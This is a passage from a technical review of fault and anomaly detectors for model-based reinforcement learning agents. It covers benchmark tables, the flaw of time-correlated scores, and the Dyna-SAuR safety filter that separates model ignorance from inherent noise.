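COTD is also designed to combine noise and ignorance. Prashant and colleagues define a transition as abnormal if it was unlikely in training, either because the agent rarely visited the state or because the outcome there is highly random. Their test compared frequently visited, predictable states with rarely visited, highly random ones, so it can't show whether the score responds to unfamiliarity or randomness. An alarm that follows this definition would keep going off in a slippery area that the robot crosses every day.

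For each of four environments, the experiment used 1,000 unchanged episodes, 500 with random disturbances of the actions, and 500 with altered physical properties such as gravity or mass. The table gives the AUROC averaged over both kinds of change.

| Environment | COTD | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Pendulum | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
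| Pole on cart | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

COTD clearly leads on the lunar lander and leads slightly elsewhere. DEXTER did better than COTD on the other three environments when random disturbances affected only the actions.

### Scores that change with elapsed time

In the experiments on PEDM, DEXTER and DEEDEE, the fault starts at a random moment and lasts until the end of the episode. Steps count as normal before the onset and faulty after it, so late steps are faulty more often than early ones.

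A score that only counts steps since the start of the episode would do well in such a test. If the onset is equally likely at any moment and all episodes have the same length, its AUROC is 5/6 (0.83), although it contains no information about the fault. A score that falls steadily would get 1/6 (0.17).

In the minor-fault tests on the cart, the methods that Haider and colleagues compared with PEDM scored between 0.23 and 0.46, which is below chance. Haider and colleagues explain that the robot moves briefly at the start and then stays in a stable position. States from the moving phase are rare in the data, so methods that score rarity give their highest scores to normal steps at the start.

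Some of the good results may also be due to scores that rise with time. A score that responds to a fault should respond more strongly when the fault is severe. On the cart, however, Nasvytis and colleagues found that DEXTER detected minor faults better than severe ones, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.76 compared with 0.55 to 0.71. For the Pusher, Aljaafari and colleagues report DEEDEE values of 0.84 or 0.85 for three of the five faults. These values are identical for the minor and severe versions of each fault and close to the step counter's value.

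### Fifteen detectors with matched-time scoring

Mittag and colleagues remove this effect by pairing every faulty episode with a fault-free one that has the same random seed. If a fault starts at step 167, they compare the two episodes' scores at the same later step, such as step 300. The step counter would have the same value in both, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

To measure how much the older method overstates detectors' performance, they labelled the later part of completely clean episodes as faulty. Eight of their 15 detectors, including PEDM and their own, distinguished these steps from the earlier ones. DEXTER did not, which is evidence against elapsed time as the reason for its odd results on minor faults, but the six environments did not include the cart or the Pusher. In their earlier benchmark on the lunar lander, matched-time scoring reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90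 to 0.54.

The ACTI detector has two networks. One predicts the change from the current state to the next, and the other predicts the reverse step. ACTI compares how well the two predictions fit, measures how far the result is from its clean average at that time step, and averages the last 20 values. The idea comes from physics, where a process can be more or less reversible.

The experiments used ten agents trained in each of the six environments. The detectors were fitted separately to each agent's data, and the severity of the faults was set without reference to any detector's results. The table gives averages over the environments. The false-positive rate is measured at a threshold that detects 95% of faulty steps, and the delay is measured at a threshold that 5% of clean steps exceed.

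| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.13 | 11 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.22 | 13 |
| One deterministic network, standardised residual | 0.911 | 0.24 | 12 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.21 | 46 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 0.29 | 132 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 0.35 | 27 |

The delays depend on a lenient threshold. An alarm that goes off on 5% of clean steps would produce about 50 false alarms in a clean episode of 1,000 steps.

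Most of ACTI's benefit came from averaging over 20 steps, which raised its AUROC by 0.040 at medium severity. That is about the size of its whole lead over PEDM, which scores each transition alone, so a smoothed PEDM might close much of the gap. The lead does not come from a better treatment of uncertainty, since ACTI has no ensemble and describes the forward errors with one covariance for all states. Removing ACTI's reverse network left its AUROC practically unchanged and sped up fault detection by about two steps, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the version with only the forward network.

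The single deterministic network is an even more direct comparison for the variance split because it has no variance output and no ensemble disagreement. Its AUROC was only 0.006 below PEDM's, and it scored a transition about 350 times faster. On these tests, the ensemble's extra information about noise and ignorance barely improved detection.

The main averages cover four kinds of fault: added sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden jump in the recorded observations, and a stuck actuator. Only the stuck actuator affects the robot itself; the others alter the recorded data afterwards, so they test for broken sensors rather than a changed transition law. Mittag and colleagues screened nine kinds of fault but kept only those whose severity they could control in every environment.

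Results for changed dynamics are available for some environments, including the lunar lander. When the program multiplied each change of state by a constant after the fault began, ACTI reached 0.81 and PEDM 0.79. For a gradual version of this fault, PEDM reached 0.73 and ACTI 0.72. Ensemble disagreement reached only 0.54 on the first fault and 0.53 on the second, which agrees with the argument that disagreement misses changes in states the model already knows.

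### How noisy the normal systems were

An alarm needs accurate variance outputs only if the normal system's noise varies between states. The table describes the noise in the tests.

| Test | Randomness in the normal system | Change to detect |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM's four robots | None described | Altered masses, actions and forces |
| ARNO and ARNS | Independent noise of constant size, costing up to half the reward | The noise becomes correlated |
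| COTD's four environments | Weak wind and turbulence on the lunar lander | Altered physics, disturbed actions |
| The 15 detectors | Small process noise on three walking or running robots | Mostly sensor faults |

Haider and colleagues define the transition law as a function that gives a single next state for each state and action. In their tests, they add random noise to the actions only as a fault. PEDM's success therefore shows only that an ensemble can learn deterministic dynamics well enough to detect strong changes.

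Prashant and colleagues trained on a lunar lander with wind and turbulence settings of 0.3, then raised those settings to as much as 40 in the altered episodes. Here again, strong randomness is a change to detect rather than part of normal operation.

The study of 15 detectors comes closer, because Mittag and colleagues added what they describe as small process noise to the half-cheetah, the ant and the humanoid in both clean and faulty runs. Faults that scale the dynamics were numerically unstable on those three robots, so the results for those faults come only from environments without the added noise. The stuck actuator is the only fault that combines process noise with a physical change.

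ARNO and ARNS have substantial noise, but the amount is the same in every state and doesn't differ before and after the change. An ensemble that reported twice the true variance everywhere would do no worse after calibration on clean data. Testing whether an ensemble separates model ignorance from noise would require a machine that is quiet in some states and noisy in others, with the same physical fault in both, and none of these tests has that design. With such a machine, a wrong variance would show up as missed faults in the quiet states and false alarms in the noisy ones.

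### Safety filters that respond to ignorance

A safety filter checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to failure. It needs to respond differently to noise and ignorance. It can let a robot cross a slippery floor that the model knows well if the slips never end in a fall. But on an unfamiliar floor, the model's predictions are unreliable.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues built a safety filter called Dyna-SAuR that separates model ignorance from inherent noise (*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It needs some initial data and a definition of failure, such as a fallen robot, but no physical model. The filter treats a state and action as sufficiently certain if the entropy of the Infoprop prediction, which measures the uncertainty left by ignorance, is below a threshold. Noise stays in the simulated rollouts, where it counts against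 an action only if it leads to failure.

The method repeats a cycle:

1. Train a probabilistic ensemble on all transitions so far.
2. Train the filter entirely inside the model, so that it avoids both failures and uncertain states, until it passes a test.
3. Train the agent behind the filter and collect new transitions from the environment.

The new data enlarge the region where the model is certain, so the next filter can allow more.

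For each state, the filter draws a boundary through the action space and forbids everything on one side. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one. When the action is a single number between −1 and 1, a filter output of 0.5 permits all actions from 0 to 1, and an output of 0.75 permits only those from 0.5 to 1. Training includes a small penalty on large outputs to discourage the filter from forbidding more than it must.

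The filter earns a reward of 1 for each safe and certain step, and $-1/(1-\gamma)$ when it leaves that region, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If it leaves after $T$ steps, the discounted sum is $(1 - 2\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. Solving for $T$ gives a bound on the expected time until the first exit:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \log_\gamma \frac{1 - Q(1-\gamma)}{2}$$

where $Q$ is the expected discounted sum. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $Q$ lies between −100 and 100. A value of 0 implies at least 69 steps on average, and a value of 90 implies at least 298.

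Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart with a pole that has to reach a goal and on a simulated two-legged walker. It performed at least as well as established safe reinforcement learning methods, with at least 100 times fewer failures during training. This comparison is between complete methods, so it doesn't show how much the threshold on ignorance contributes.

The bound holds only inside the model and only when the values of $Q$ are accurate. Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate throughout the region it labels certain, and they check this by experiment. They define safety as a high probability of avoiding failure over a limited number of steps, because unbounded noise makes it impossible to guarantee safety indefinitely.

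The filter can wrongly treat a state as certain in two ways. If all members extrapolate to the same wrong prediction, as with the excavator at full command, the entropy is low and the filter accepts the state. The Infoprop score also levels off at the noise estimate. If the threshold is set high because other states are noisier, it can lie above that level in a quiet state, and the filter will then accept the quiet state however much the members disagree.

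A predictive safety filter looks ahead for a sequence of actions that keeps the system safe, and allows the agent's action only if one exists. UPSi, the filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, also estimates model ignorance from disagreement among ensemble members, so it too would miss an error that all members share.
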